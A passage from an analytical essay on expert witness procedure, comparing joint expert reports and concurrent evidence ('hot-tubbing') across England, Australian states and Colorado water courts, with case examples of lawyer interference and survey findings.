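The code also deals with clients who want their expert to concede nothing. The clause, quoted in Hearsay The Legal Podcast's *What is the Expert Code of Conduct*, says experts must use their independent judgment, must try to reach agreement, and must ignore anyone who tells or asks them not to agree. An instruction to agree would presumably breach the duty of independent judgment too, but the clause explicitly bans only instructions not to agree, evidently because its drafters worried more about experts who refuse to agree than about those who agree too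 readily.

Agreement also binds the experts more than it does in England, at least formally. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Joint Conferences of Expert Witnesses* (2005) lists "binding experts to their position" among the aims of a conference. If an expert later departs from an agreed point, a lawyer can use the joint report in cross-examination.

Rule 31.26 makes it harder for the parties to use the joint report as evidence on disputed points than on agreed ones. In one appeal, reported on the legal news site Mondaq, a party had put forward one expert's opinion from a joint report, but nobody had put forward the other expert's statement that the evidence was insufficient for that conclusion. The appeal court held that the rule allowed the opinion in because the first expert had already given it in a supplementary report. The decision makes sense under evidence law, but it shows that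 a judge may see only one side of a disagreement even when the joint report records both.

### Queensland: the joint report first

Judge Rackemann's preference for early meetings is built into the rules of Queensland's Planning and Environment Court. Under the Queensland Government's *Planning and Environment Court Rules 2018*, once experts have met, their joint report counts as each expert's report for the hearing. An expert may add a separate report only on a disagreement recorded in the joint report, and that separate report may not raise a new matter without the court's permission. Mondaq's *Changes to practice and procedure in the Planning Environment Court* explains that under earlier, stricter rules, an individual report could not contradict or depart from the joint one.

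Before the experts meet, each side must give its own expert enough information and opportunity to investigate the facts. By the time of the meeting, an expert may well have formed a view, and may have told the client about it, but has not yet defended it in a document served on the other side.

The rules then restrict contact with the client until the joint report is finished. Experts who need information from a party must ask in writing, and every expert and party gets a copy of the request at the same time. The party must show its answer to the other parties at least five business days before the experts receive it, unless they all agree to a shorter period. Experts can still attend a mediation with the parties. All the experts and parties can see any other communication between them, but the judge usually can't.

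Having the experts write together first should loosen their ties to their clients, although adversarial allegiance can set in as soon as they read the files. But it also makes the experts less independent of each other. When two experts write separately for opposing clients and reach the same conclusion, the judge has something close to two opinions, whereas agreement between experts who wrote together first may amount to only one.

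Queensland's order is probably better if the main danger is that experts will exaggerate for their clients. The separate reports are worth having despite their drawbacks if the bigger risk is that one expert will persuade the other, or that both come from a profession with interests to protect.

Queensland does limit the experts' control in one respect, because their joint reports do not automatically narrow or widen the issues in dispute. A council there assumed that an appeal would cover both the issues the court had already defined and any the experts had elaborated on. The law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley reports in *Planning and Environment Court allows application* that the court called this a misunderstanding. The council had to ask the court to add its new ground, about the demolition of a music room, and the court agreed.

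### Colorado: experts who exchange working models

Colorado has special courts for water rights disputes. *Adversarial Collaboration* (Snyder, Luecke and Thorson, 2013) traces these courts' rules on experts to a crisis on the South Platte River. In 2006, during a drought, the state shut down hundreds of high-capacity wells to protect people with older rights to the river. Thousands of acres of cropland dried up, and water users complained that the courts were slow and expensive. The state's Supreme Court set up a committee. Mariam Masid's survey of 74 judges and other officials who decide water cases in various states also influenced the committee. In the survey, 59% said they frequently met adversarial bias in experts. About 36% believed that somebody had edited the content of expert reports, and another 31% were unsure.

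The committee's experts group considered concurrent evidence and rejected it, but kept the conference and the joint report, the other two parts of the Australian procedure. Colorado's rule took effect in July 2009.

The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Uniform Local Rules for All State Water Court Divisions* require the experts to meet twice without lawyers. The applicant, who wants the court to approve a use of water, discloses its expert evidence at least 280 days before trial. The experts first meet within the next 49 days. The applicant's expert can then correct or add to the report before the opponents disclose their own expert evidence, which they must do at least 161 days before trial. The experts meet again within 28 days of that disclosure and then have 21 days to write their joint statement. This order lets an expert fix a plain mistake before the other side has built a case on it.

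The disputes are usually about a hydrologic model, a simplified mathematical representation of a river or an underground body of water. Someone who wants to pump from a new well, for example, needs to know how much less water will reach the river, and when. Snyder and colleagues explain that a model's reliability depends on how well it would have predicted past events, that the field data needed to check parts of it may not exist, and that few people besides its builders can see how it works. A judge cannot assess such a model by listening to its builder describe it.

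Colorado therefore requires each side to hand over a working electronic version of any model its expert relied on, with all the input and output files. The sample joint statement that accompanies the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Rule Change 2011(09)* (2011) shows why this is useful. The experts in the sample agree, for example, that a model based on Modflow, a standard groundwater program, is an appropriate way to estimate certain delayed flows. But they dispute whether the applicant used the right value for "river conductance", which governs how easily water passes between the river and the ground. An opposing expert who has the files can rerun the model with another value. If the result hardly changes, the judge can set that dispute aside. If it changes a lot, everyone knows that they need better data on river conductance.

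Running the model again is better than comparing two experts' descriptions, but it shows only how much an assumption affects the result, not which value is true. Two experts who use the same sparse measurements may also get the same wrong answer from different models.

The experts' joint statement goes to the parties, not the judge. The rules treat it like a settlement offer, which keeps it out of the trial. The lawyers use it to write their own list of disputed issues, which they file at least 84 days before trial. Some lawyers argued that before trial they could still use material from the experts' meetings. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Rule Change 2018(08)* (2018) limited that use to preparing the statements and reports that the rule itself provides for. The secrecy should make experts more willing to concede a point, but it also means the judge gets the list of disputes from the lawyers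 rather than the experts.

In the first years, there was little evidence of how well this worked. By the summer of 2013, Snyder and colleagues had found no case that had gone to trial under the new rules. The hydrologists and engineers they interviewed said the meetings were clarifying the disputes and sometimes led to settlement. One interviewee thought the result could depend on how well the chair led the discussion. Under the official guide, the applicant's expert chairs the meeting and writes the first draft. Another interviewee said the work before trial had become more complex and more expensive.

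### How lawyers get into the document

Lawyers can legitimately influence a joint report because they help write the questions. This can cause problems even when nobody breaks a rule. In *Welsh v Walsall Healthcare* (2018), the two sides gave their experts separate agendas that largely overlapped. Mrs Justice Yip, quoted in No. 5 Chambers' *Experts' Agendas* (2018), complained that this made the joint statement longer and was "simply not the best way to focus on the issues". She called it a worrying trend and warned that courts might start to penalise it in costs.

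The guide for England's Technology and Construction Court, which hears building disputes, says lawyers must not negotiate or draft the experts' joint statement. They may suggest a change only in exceptional circumstances, when they seriously fear the court will misunderstand the statement or be misled by it. They must then raise the point with all the experts.

The leading decision is *BDW v Integral Geotechnique* (2018), a developer's claim against a geotechnical engineer over a site report. Fontaine (2022), in *Patricia Andrews and Ors v Kronospan Limited*, recounts that the defendant's expert revealed under cross-examination that he had sent a first draft of the joint statement to his client's solicitors and made some changes after hearing from them. The judge in *BDW* called this "a serious transgression" but imposed no sanction, because the expert had not known the rule and had not significantly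 changed the substance of his opinion.

Fontaine, a senior judge of the High Court, had a much worse case before her. The 159 claimants lived in Chirk, in Wales, and complained of dust, noise and smells from a wood-processing plant. In 2021 their dust expert, Dr Gibson, worked on a joint statement with the company's expert, Dr Datson. Dr Gibson repeatedly sent the drafts to the residents' solicitors without Dr Datson's knowledge. The solicitors made 68 comments, mostly about typing errors and formatting, but the residents accepted that at least 16 were about content. In one email, the solicitors suggested that Dr Gibson "unpick the 5 points" behind one of Dr Datson's conclusions.

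The residents' side said that Dr Gibson had changed his position on only one matter, whether the number of complaints matched the number of claimants. Fontaine could not tell whether this was true, and Dr Gibson gave no evidence to explain himself. She concluded that he seemed to regard himself as the residents' advocate. She revoked their permission to use him, after they had spent about £255,000 on his fees, but allowed them to look for a replacement. She did not think it would be enough for the company to question Dr Gibson about the emails at trial, because the evidence was so technical that the court relied heavily on it being untainted.

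Lawyers can also remove an agreement from a joint statement. Mosby, in *When lawyers interfere with a Joint Statement*, describes *Glover v Fluid Structural Engineers* (2024), in which property owners claimed on an insurance policy after their new basement damaged the houses next door. The draft joint statement included the point that nobody can build such a basement under a Victorian terrace without some cracking in the neighbouring houses. The owners' expert had written "Agreed" beside it. The policy excluded damage that was foreseeably inevitable, so this was an awkward point for their expert to accept. The owners' solicitors replaced the sentence with wording about the exclusion and changed "Agreed" to "noted for reference".

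The insurer's expert became suspicious because the new language did not sound like an engineer's. The solicitors at first denied that the concerns were valid, then admitted what they had done and apologised. The judge found substantial and impermissible interference, although the limited evidence did not suggest that the solicitors had tried to change their expert's opinion on the central issues. He let the owners change experts.

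In all three cases the interference came to light partly by luck, through a question at trial in one, persistent letters in another, and an odd turn of phrase in the third. A judge who had only the finished statement would have seen nothing wrong with it. We therefore can't tell from these cases how common the practice is, but they show that banning lawyers from the experts' meeting does little good if the experts can email them the draft.

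### When agreed points are not agreed

A joint report can also contain a false agreement, a point listed as agreed although one of the experts still doubts it or merely gave way. The rules in England, New South Wales and Queensland make this easier than necessary, because they require experts to give reasons for their disagreements but not for their agreements, which the court is least likely to examine. The Academy of Experts also asks for the basis of each agreement, a sensible precaution that takes little effort. Queensland relies on a declaration that each expert genuinely holds the opinions in the report, but an expert who has already given way will probably sign that too.

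An expert can give way for bad reasons, such as the other's seniority or a wish to finish, and the joint report will not show this dominance effect. If the experts also wrote separate reports, readers can at least see that an expert changed position. In a New South Wales dispute over building defects, described by Kerin Benson Lawyers, the experts for the apartment owners and for the developer gave vastly different estimates of the repair costs in separate reports, then agreed in their joint report. Anyone who compared the documents could ask whether new information had changed an expert's mind or the two had simply compromised. A compromise figure may be a reasonable way to settle a lawsuit, but it is not necessarily what either expert believes the repairs would cost.

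Other false agreements come from the wording. Two experts may sign the same sentence but mean different things by it, or one may accept it only on an unstated assumption. In the Colorado sample, a reader who saw only the agreed point about Modflow might think that the experts accepted the applicant's model, when they accepted the type of model but disputed a number inside it. Colorado's guide sensibly says that if the experts disagree about how to summarise an issue, the joint statement should record that disagreement too. This rule is especially useful because one expert normally writes the draft, in both England and Colorado, and the others may accept imperfect wording.

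An expert who has second thoughts after signing the joint report faces obstacles to voicing them. In New South Wales, the other side's lawyer can confront the expert with the report. In Queensland, an expert who materially changes an opinion must notify the client in writing, with reasons. The client must then obtain and serve a supplementary report and apply to the court for directions, and the expert can testify only with the court's permission. There is good reason for these obstacles, since a disappointed client may pressure an expert to withdraw a concession. But they also discourage an expert who conceded too easily from correcting the mistake, and a judge will find it hard to tell which of these has happened.

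A few questions in court may then be the only way left to find out that the experts never really agreed. But a busy judge may stop a lawyer from cross-examining on an agreed point to save time, and this can seem reasonable. English law at least gives the lawyer an argument for asking, because the experts' agreement does not bind the parties.

### A joint report, and what it leaves out

Suppose a farmer sues a quarry, claiming that it dried up his well by pumping groundwater out of its pit. Dr Ames is the farmer's expert and Dr Boyd is the quarry's. Their (invented) joint report has three points:

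1. **Agreed:** The water level in the well fell by 4 metres between 2020 and 2024.
2. **Agreed:** The computer model in Dr Ames's report is a suitable way to estimate the effect of the pumping.
3. **Disputed:** How much of the fall did the pumping cause? Dr Ames says 3 metres, because a test at the quarry showed that water moves easily through the rock. Dr Boyd says 1 metre, because drilling records from near the well show a layer of clay, which would slow the water down.

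The judge learns from this half page that the quarry can no longer plausibly say its pumping had no effect, because its own expert puts the effect at a metre. The dispute over the remaining 2 metres depends largely on whether the clay extends between the well and the quarry, which somebody could check by drilling a hole halfway. The judge can assess that evidence without being able to assess groundwater modelling.

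But suppose that both experts took the figure of 4 metres from the farmer's own notebook. The first agreement then rests on one person's measurements, and the second expert's signature adds almost no support. Suppose also that Dr Boyd was convinced before the meeting that the model was too coarse to represent a thin layer of clay. She agreed to the second point anyway, because Dr Ames was senior to her and had built the model, and she had no time to build another. This false agreement also undermines the third point, because Dr Ames got his 3 metres from a model that may not account for the clay. Finally, a neighbour has sunk several irrigation wells since 2020, but neither expert mentions them because neither side's lawyers put them on the agenda.

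In England, Dr Boyd would normally have criticised the model in her separate report, and the judge could ask why she had changed her mind. In Queensland there might be no earlier report, and she could not criticise the model in a later one without permission, because the joint report records no disagreement about it. In New South Wales her position would depend on which order the court had chosen, and if she attacked the model at the trial, the farmer's lawyer would show her her signature on the joint report. In Colorado the judge would never see the joint report, but Dr Boyd would have Dr Ames's working model on her own computer and could try adding the clay to see whether the 3 metres changed. The neighbour's wells would not come up under any of the four procedures unless somebody thought to ask about them.

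## England and Wales: joint testimony as judges, lawyers and experts rated it

English courts piloted concurrent evidence before adding it to their rules, and an official advisory body later surveyed judges, lawyers and experts about it. Most respondents who had used it liked it. Only six judges rated it, and all six thought it had helped the court decide.

Sir Rupert Jackson, an appeal judge, looked into the procedure in 2009 while reviewing the cost of civil litigation. Jackson (2016), in *Concurrent Expert Evidence*, recalls that judges and practitioners in New South Wales told him it saved time and money. He also watched a training film that re-enacted a real case with four experts, and concluded that England should try the procedure.

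England had less to gain from joint testimony than Australia did. The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016) explains that some English courts have heard opposing experts in the same field one directly after the other for more than 40 years, so the long gaps between experts that Rares complained of are uncommon. English experts also generally meet and write a joint statement whether or not they will testify together. The English evidence is therefore mostly about what joint questioning adds when the other parts of the Australian procedure, or something like them, are already in place.

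### The Manchester pilot

The pilot began in June 2010 in Manchester's Mercantile Court, which heard business disputes, and its Technology and Construction Court. It was voluntary and followed guidelines instead of formal rules, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial pilots for civil litigation costs review*. Judges picked cases that seemed suitable and invited the parties to take part. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Concurrent expert evidence hot tubbing recommended as optional procedure* (2012) notes that judges were not to recommend joint testimony if anyone doubted an expert's credibility or independence. This restriction was prudent, but it excluded the cases that would have tested the procedure hardest.

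Dame Hazel Genn, a legal scholar at University College London, evaluated the pilot by sending questionnaires to the participants. When she published an interim report in January 2012, the parties in about 18 cases had agreed to joint testimony, but experts had testified jointly at trial in only three. Most of the other cases had settled. Genn admitted that three cases were too few for solid conclusions.

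Pamplin (2012), in *The heat is on*, describes all three. In the first, engineers disagreed about whether some motor vehicles were fit for purpose. The lawyers on both sides found the session efficient and thought it made the evidence easier to compare. The judge and the winning side's solicitor also thought it tested the experts more rigorously than ordinary cross-examination would have, but the losing side's solicitor and both barristers thought it tested them less rigorously. Since the winning side's barrister shared these doubts, losing the case does not fully explain them. Barristers know best which questions they did not get to ask, although they also had the most to lose from a procedure that took the questioning away from them.

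One of the engineers, who had been giving evidence for more than 40 years, liked being able to tell the judge immediately why he disagreed with the other expert. In an ordinary trial, he would have had to explain the point to a barrister, who might not fully grasp it, and hope the barrister put it properly to the other expert.

The second case concerned damaged cargo, and the judge thought the procedure would work best where the experts disagreed on fairly narrow issues. The third was a boundary dispute between two landowners. The judge thought the surveyors' joint session had saved as much as half the court time, but little money, because the parties had already paid for the preparation. According to the interim report, neither surveyor returned the questionnaire, but one of them, John Seed, told Pamplin that he had. Seed was pleased with the session, except that the losing side's barrister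 had conducted a conventional cross-examination anyway. Without Seed's answers, the report had replies from only three experts, and one of those replies was incomplete.

Genn nevertheless recommended that judges should be able to order joint testimony whether or not the parties agreed. This became possible in April 2013, when the procedure was added as paragraph 11 of Practice Direction 35, which supplements the court rules on experts. Genn discussed her findings further that year in the article *Getting to the truth*. Locke (2016), in *Time to empty the tub?*, found it curious that the report had supported a rule change while describing its own evidence as "admittedly slim".

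Giving judges another option requires little evidence, because a judge who dislikes it need not use it. Dropping the consent requirement is harder to justify. All of the pilot's evidence came from parties who had agreed to take part and experts whose honesty nobody had seriously challenged, so it revealed little about what happens when a judge imposes the procedure on an unwilling party. David Waksman, the judge who ran the pilot and described his experience in an appendix to Jackson's lecture, still thought it wise to get everyone's consent.

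### Back-to-back, judge-led and hybrid sessions

Under the 2013 text, the experts took the oath together and worked through an agenda based on their joint statement. On each issue, the judge could ask the experts in turn for their views, question them, and invite them to comment on each other's answers or question each other. The lawyers could then ask questions, but were discouraged from conducting a full cross-examination. Finally, the judge could summarise the experts' positions and ask them to correct the summary. This last step takes only a few minutes and is especially useful for a lay judge, because the people best able to spot a misunderstanding are still in the witness box.

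The Council found that judges had departed from this text in many ways. In **back-to-back evidence**, the lawyers keep control of the questioning but go issue by issue. In a dispute over a badly built block of flats, they might question the owner's engineer and then the builder's engineer about the roof before moving on to the drains. This form is older than the pilot and common in disputes with a long list of defects. The Council counted it as concurrent evidence because the experts take the oath together, although they do not really testify together. In a **judge-led session**, which is hot-tubbing in the strict sense, the judge asks most of the questions.

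Mr Justice Edwards-Stuart ordered a **hybrid** of the two in *Fluor v ZPMC*, a case about the steel piles for an offshore wind farm, with experts in welding, metallurgy and non-destructive testing. Each side could choose up to six topics per discipline. The judge would start each topic by asking both experts to summarise their views and where they disagreed, which he expected to take about ten minutes. The lawyers on each side would then have two hours of cross-examination per discipline, to divide among the topics as they liked. At the end, the judge would ask each expert what the real point in dispute was and why the other expert was wrong about it. Each expert therefore had to state the disagreement both before and after cross-examination, so the judge could notice if it had changed.

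Mr Justice Hayden used a looser arrangement in *Re N* (2015), when he had to decide whether life-sustaining treatment was still in the best interests of a woman with advanced multiple sclerosis. The lawyers questioned the three medical experts one at a time, but the other two could say from their seats when they disagreed. Hayden thought this discouraged posturing. It is also probably the easiest of these arrangements for a judge who is not ready to lead the questioning.

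### The Civil Justice Council's survey

The Civil Justice Council, which keeps the civil courts of England and Wales under review, surveyed users of the procedure in 2016. It sent a questionnaire to about 50 judges and received 14 replies. It reached lawyers through blogs, a legal publisher and professional associations, and experts mainly through their professional bodies. Replies came from 33 lawyers and 51 experts. Respondents were self-selected, and the Council encouraged people with a particular interest in the subject to reply.

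It asked whether joint testimony had achieved four aims better than other ways of hearing experts. The table gives the share who said yes and the number of people each share is based on.

| | Judges | Lawyers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped the court decide disputed issues | 100% (6 of 6) | 94% (30 of 32) | 71% (36 of 51) |
| Improved the quality of the evidence | 83% (5 of 6) | 84% (27 of 32) | 59% (30 of 51) |
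| Saved hearing time | 100% (6 of 6) | 56% (18 of 32) | 73% (37 of 51) |
| Saved the parties money | 33% (2 of 6) | 28% (9 of 32) | 45% (23 of 51) |

The Council's main text gives the judges' results only as percentages, with the counts in an appendix. It also rounds the experts' 59% on quality up to 60%. Half of the 14 judges had never ordered joint testimony, and one of the other seven did not answer these questions, leaving six. If only 70% of all judges with experience of the procedure approved of it, six picked at random would still all approve about 12% of the time. These six were not picked at random, and they were rating a procedure they had ordered.

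The lawyers' figures rest on more replies, but most of these lawyers had encountered joint testimony outside the courts of England and Wales. Twenty-one had encountered it in arbitration, nine in foreign or Scottish courts, and only four in the courts of England and Wales, with some lawyers counted more than once. Parties to an arbitration sometimes choose an arbitrator for technical qualifications that a lay judge lacks. The Council suggested that this practice was one reason why joint testimony was more common in arbitration. One lawyer remarked that the arbitrator had been an expert in the field and so was well placed to lead the questioning.

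The experts had more relevant experience, since 22 of them had testified this way in England and Wales. But 14 of the 50 who answered the question said that the lawyers had also fully cross-examined the other side's expert, so some of them were comparing an ordinary trial with an ordinary trial plus joint testimony. That comparison makes joint testimony look slower than it is. It also makes the quality look better than it is, because another round of questions will usually bring out something useful.

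Experts were less convinced than lawyers that joint testimony had improved the evidence. They were also almost evenly split on the Australian judges' boldest claim, that joint testimony makes experts more neutral, with 44% saying yes and 42% no. An expert could say no because they think partisan experts remain so in any format, or because they think experts are neutral anyway.

The written comments were just as divided. One expert found that colleagues became more reasonable when they faced each other directly. Several lawyers said experts gave less guarded answers to a judge than to a hostile barrister, but another thought the informality made it easier for experts to slip into arguing their client's case. Waksman and Mr Justice Roth, who used the procedure in a competition case, both saw the same danger in letting experts make opening statements.

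The respondents reported their impressions of the sessions. As in the Australian tribunal's evaluation, nobody checked whether the decisions were right. The judges all thought the procedure helped them, but this is evidence only that they felt better able to choose between the experts.

To teach lawyers and judges about the pilot, Waksman put on demonstrations in Manchester, London and Birmingham. Two forensic accountants underwent ordinary cross-examination, then repeated the exercise in a hot tub, testifying together. Although he didn't intend it, this was close to a proper comparison of the two methods. If the accountants had argued about a problem with a known answer, and a different audience had watched each version, he could have counted how many people in each audience got it right.

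### Time saved in court and spent beforehand

Judges' estimates of the time saved are quite consistent. In *Re Baby X* (2011), which concerned the care of a disabled child, Mr Justice Ryder thought that evidence which might have filled two days had taken less than four hours. In *Streetmap v Google* (2016), in which an online map company accused Google of abusing its dominance, two economists testified together for a day, and Roth thought they would otherwise have needed two days. In *Fluor*, Edwards-Stuart estimated three days instead of five.

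In these estimates, judges who had chosen the procedure were again comparing it with trials that never happened. The *Fluor* estimate is the most convincing because the judge had ordered a timetable in advance, which allowed four and a half days for the expert evidence, including cross-examination. The experts finished a day and a half early, but he may have allowed too much time.

Lawyers were much less sure than judges that joint testimony saved time. This is partly because five of the 14 lawyers who did not report a saving had seen the experts fully cross-examined as well, and hearing the same evidence twice is unlikely to shorten a trial.

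However, the judge needs more time to prepare before the trial. In an ordinary trial a judge can listen while the barristers bring out the issues, but a judge who leads the questioning has to know the issues already. Edwards-Stuart said that this was a "huge burden" on the judge, who had to prepare something like notes for cross-examining the experts in every discipline. David Grant, a construction judge who sat on the Council's working group, said that many judges had no time to prepare properly. Another judge admitted that there was usually only time to skim the experts' reports.

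Jackson answers that judges have to master the evidence sooner or later, and that doing it early makes the judgment easier to write. This is true if the case reaches judgment, but if the parties settle at the last minute, the judge has prepared for nothing. The Council also pointed out that a shorter trial with more preparation may shift some of the cost from the parties to the public, who pay for the judge's time.

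But the parties do not seem to save much money either. Only 28% of the lawyers thought joint testimony had saved their clients money, and 53% thought it had not. The Council called this finding counter-intuitive, although the judge in the Manchester boundary case had already explained much of it. Barristers must also still prepare a cross-examination, because they cannot know which questions the judge will leave out.

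Nicola Cohen of the Academy of Experts thought barristers might even need to prepare more. They cannot consult their own expert while that expert is testifying, or during an adjournment, when witnesses may not discuss the case. Rares points out that they can still ask their expert in open court, but few barristers like doing so without knowing what the expert will say.

A transcript can add to the cost. Roth found one practically essential because he could not lead the questioning and take proper notes at the same time, though Hayden managed with his own notes in *Re N*. The Council was quoted £800 to £850 a day for a transcriber, plus the cost of copies. That is trivial in a suit against Google but may be unaffordable in a county court.

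The preparation affects the quality of the questions as well as the cost, because a judge who does not understand a field may not know what to ask. One medical expert complained in the survey that the judge's questions were sometimes clinically irrelevant and missed the main issues. A barrister whom the expert had briefed before the trial would probably have asked better ones. Judge-led questioning therefore works best when the judge already has some expertise in the field.

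One solution is to teach the judge first. Before a patent trial over electromagnetic surveying, Mr Justice Birss spent a day with a neutral scientific adviser, who taught him about five technical topics. The adviser did not know the specific issues in dispute, and the parties received her materials afterwards. The case settled, but Birss was satisfied that the lesson had greatly improved his understanding. Waksman suggested a cheaper version in which the parties' experts would give the lesson together. That would work well for uncontroversial basics, but if the experts shared a mistaken assumption, they would teach it to the judge as background.

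The judges disagreed about which cases suit joint testimony. One would make it the default for valuation disputes but thought it "very dangerous" for cutting-edge science or medicine. Grant thought it could help with serious technical complexity, because the judge could establish the basics before turning to the disputed points. Waksman could not think of any field for which it was unsuitable in principle. The first judge's caution seems sensible if the judge has to lead the discussion. Two valuers who are £2 million apart usually differ over a few assumptions that an outsider can follow, but in a new area of science the judge may not be able to tell when an expert is making an assumption.

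### Seniority, fluency and the order of questions

Several survey respondents described experts dominating or deferring to one another. One lawyer had seen an expert defer to a more senior colleague. An expert wrote that it was almost "he who dominates wins". Another, who knew the opposing expert, reported becoming more vocal when joint testimony was "sprung on" him or her, while the opponent became less vocal. The survey did not ask how often such things happened, so it is impossible to say whether they are common.

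An expert can dominate joint testimony without being rude, and the format can reward a fluent partisan even if it exposes an obvious one. In Singapore, a judge let experts raise their hands to comment out of turn, then asked each of the others whether they agreed. An expert who took part thought this worked well but "certainly advantaged the more fluent and best prepared experts". The same expert said that putting the experts side by side had helped the judge identify those acting as advocates for their clients.

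Rehearsal may also be harder to detect in a hot tub. One lawyer thought judges were worse at spotting "schooled-up" experts there than under conventional cross-examination. This is plausible, because an expert can prepare for a published agenda, but a barrister can jump between topics and return to an awkward answer an hour later. Other lawyers in the survey found experts' answers more candid in a hot tub. Both views may be right about different experts, and a lay judge has little evidence for telling a candid expert from a rehearsed one.

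A judge can also give one expert an advantage by accident. Among the experts, 39% said they had not been asked exactly the same questions as the opposing expert, and 44% of the lawyers had noticed this too. Some of this is harmless, since a good follow-up question depends on the previous answer. The order of speaking is a clearer problem. 75% of the lawyers said the judge had alternated which expert answered first, but 61% of the experts said the judge had not. The two groups were mostly describing different hearings, so both could be right.

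A fixed speaking order can keep an expert from replying to criticism. One claimant's expert described sitting first in a row of three, with two defence experts from the same field, and having to answer first. The other two could criticise the answer, but the claimant's expert had no chance to reply and eventually interrupted to ask the judge for one. The judge agreed. A more timid expert might have kept quiet, leaving both criticisms unanswered. Goldman suggested that novices could judge experts partly by whose rebuttals go unanswered, but in this case that would have depended on the order in which the experts sat.

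Alex Gunning, a barrister with long experience of joint testimony in arbitration, did not think dominant personalities were much of a problem. He argued that parties try to choose experts who will do well under cross-examination, and that such people are unlikely to let another expert dominate them. A barrister would probably also embarrass any expert who would be outmatched in a joint session. Chris Easton, a building surveyor who had testified in four hot tubs, thought the session just exposes the weakness of an expert's evidence, though he warned the stronger expert not to appear overbearing.

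Gunning is right that ordinary trials also reward confidence, and critics of joint testimony should not compare it with an ideal procedure. But contradicting a senior member of one's own profession is different from standing up to a barrister, because the senior colleague may later referee the expert's papers or be asked to recommend someone for a job. An expert can be firm with lawyers and still defer to the surgeon who trained him. In an ordinary trial, an expert's own barrister can also ask further questions to restore the strength of his evidence, but only 14% of the experts in the survey said that this had happened after the judge's questioning. Gunning's argument is strongest for large arbitrations, where both sides can afford a formidable expert.

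Friendliness can have a similar effect. One psychiatrist got on well with the opposing psychiatrist and liked having an experienced colleague to share in answering the judge's questions. But a judge who hears two experts compose an answer together is no longer getting two independent opinions. A lawyer observed that hot-tubbing tends to lead to a middle ground instead of a win for either expert. That middle ground is a mistake if one of the experts was right to begin with.

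### Safeguards, and what the courts adopted

The Council drafted a guidance note for judges and lawyers. Its main suggestions for keeping joint questioning fair were that judges should:

- consider whether the experts are of roughly equal seniority, whether they are hostile to each other, and whether one side has many more of them;
- make sure that they have enough time to prepare, and can acquire enough knowledge of the subject to lead the discussion;
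- put equivalent questions to each expert, or at least give each an equivalent chance to address every issue;
- alternate which expert answers first;
- decide whether the lawyers should cross-examine after each topic, at the end, or not at all;
- seat the experts so that they have equal standing and can address the judge equally easily;
- keep ordinary cross-examination for any serious challenge to an expert's competence, independence or credibility.

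It also recommended that the parties send the experts a copy of the order for joint testimony as soon as the judge made it, with a plain-English explanation of the procedure. In the survey, 35% of the experts had learned only on the day of the hearing that they would testify jointly, and one had five minutes' warning. Short notice probably favours whichever expert is better at improvising.

The Council worried most about lawyers losing the chance to test an expert's opinion, partly because a joint statement can contain false agreement. One lawyer in the survey described a judge who refused to allow cross-examination on points where the experts seemed to agree in their joint report. The Council's redraft of the practice direction would have let lawyers ask about issues the judge had missed, but it kept the advice against full cross-examination.

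The committee that writes the rules approved amendments in 2017. HSF Kramer's *New provisions for concurrent expert evidence or hot tubbing* (2017) reports that the new text reserves the term "concurrent" for the hot tub and treats issue-by-issue questioning by lawyers as a separate option. The version on the Ministry of Justice website, updated in October 2023, gives lawyers a larger role than the Council had asked for. The judge "will" invite them to ask questions, whereas the 2013 text said only that they "may" do so, and the text no longer advises against a full cross-examination. The judge may set the agenda or let the parties draft one for the court's approval.

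The practice direction does not require equivalent questions, an alternating order or equal seating. A party whose expert always has to answer first can object, but the direction contains no rule against this. The rule makers thus protected lawyers' chance to challenge an expert better than experts' chance to answer each other. Cross-examination can make up for some unfairness in the judge's questioning if the lawyer notices it and understands what the expert would have said.

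Joint testimony was still fairly rare in England when the Council reported. The Expert Witness Institute polled 154 experts, and the *New Law Journal* reported in November 2016 that only 15% of them, or about 23 people, had taken part in it, and that they were positive about it. In May 2016 a large set of construction barristers asked its members about their experience of joint testimony, and 15 replied. One had forgotten that the procedure existed, four gave no opinion on its merits, seven spoke favourably, and three were hostile.

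Jackson noted that most of the judges and practitioners who were hostile to joint testimony had never used it, and he took this as a sign that it would spread. Some of them may well have come to favour it after using it. But people who expect to dislike a procedure also tend to avoid it, especially when judges prefer to have the parties' consent. Lawyers who had used joint testimony would therefore view it more favourably than other lawyers even if using it changed nobody's mind.

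The Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court for competition disputes, has since used joint testimony in some very large cases. When Royal Mail and BT sued the truck maker DAF for overcharging, the parties filed 48 expert reports. The Expert Witness Institute's *Too much of a good thing* reports that expert evidence took up about 12 of the 25 trial days, with joint testimony on some issues. Joint questioning may shorten a hearing, but the Tribunal still has to read the reports. It complained that the volume of evidence was "highly burdensome" and urged restraint on parties in similar cases.

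Economists will probably keep testifying in these cases. Compass Lexecon's *The Competition Appeal Tribunal's Practice Direction on economic evidence* (2026) quotes the Tribunal's president, Mrs Justice Bacon, as saying that economic evidence is "almost always central" to the Tribunal's final decisions. The Tribunal is better equipped than most courts to follow such evidence because it usually includes an economist on the panel in difficult cases. Its experience, like that of the Australian tribunals with specialist members, is therefore only a partial guide to how a judge without specialist training would manage.

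In December 2025 the Tribunal issued its own practice direction on experts, which Global Competition Review's *The Road Ahead After the UK CAT Practice Direction* (2026) describes as comprehensive. One provision, quoted in the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Clare Mary Joan Spottiswoode CBE v Nexans France S.A.S. & Others* (2026), allows the Tribunal to make parties with aligned interests on an issue share one expert. This could prevent the kind of imbalance Roth had described to the Council. In a case brought by National Grid that settled before trial, the claimant's one expert would have faced four for the defendants. A judge can mistake four experts who agree for four independent sources, even if the defendants chose them all because they would say much the same thing.

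## Two experiments with partisan experts and mock jurors

The English and Australian surveys could only record whether people thought joint testimony had worked. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same case, change only the procedure, and see whether the experts' opinions or the jurors' verdicts change. Two American teams have published such experiments, one with people acting as experts and the other with people acting as jurors. Neither found much sign of the benefits that judges describe.

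### Partisan experts write a joint report

Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, tested the boldest claim for the procedure, that it makes experts less partisan. They asked clinicians and advanced doctoral students in clinical psychology to judge whether a fictional man accused of robbing a bank was criminally responsible or had been too mentally ill for the law to blame him.

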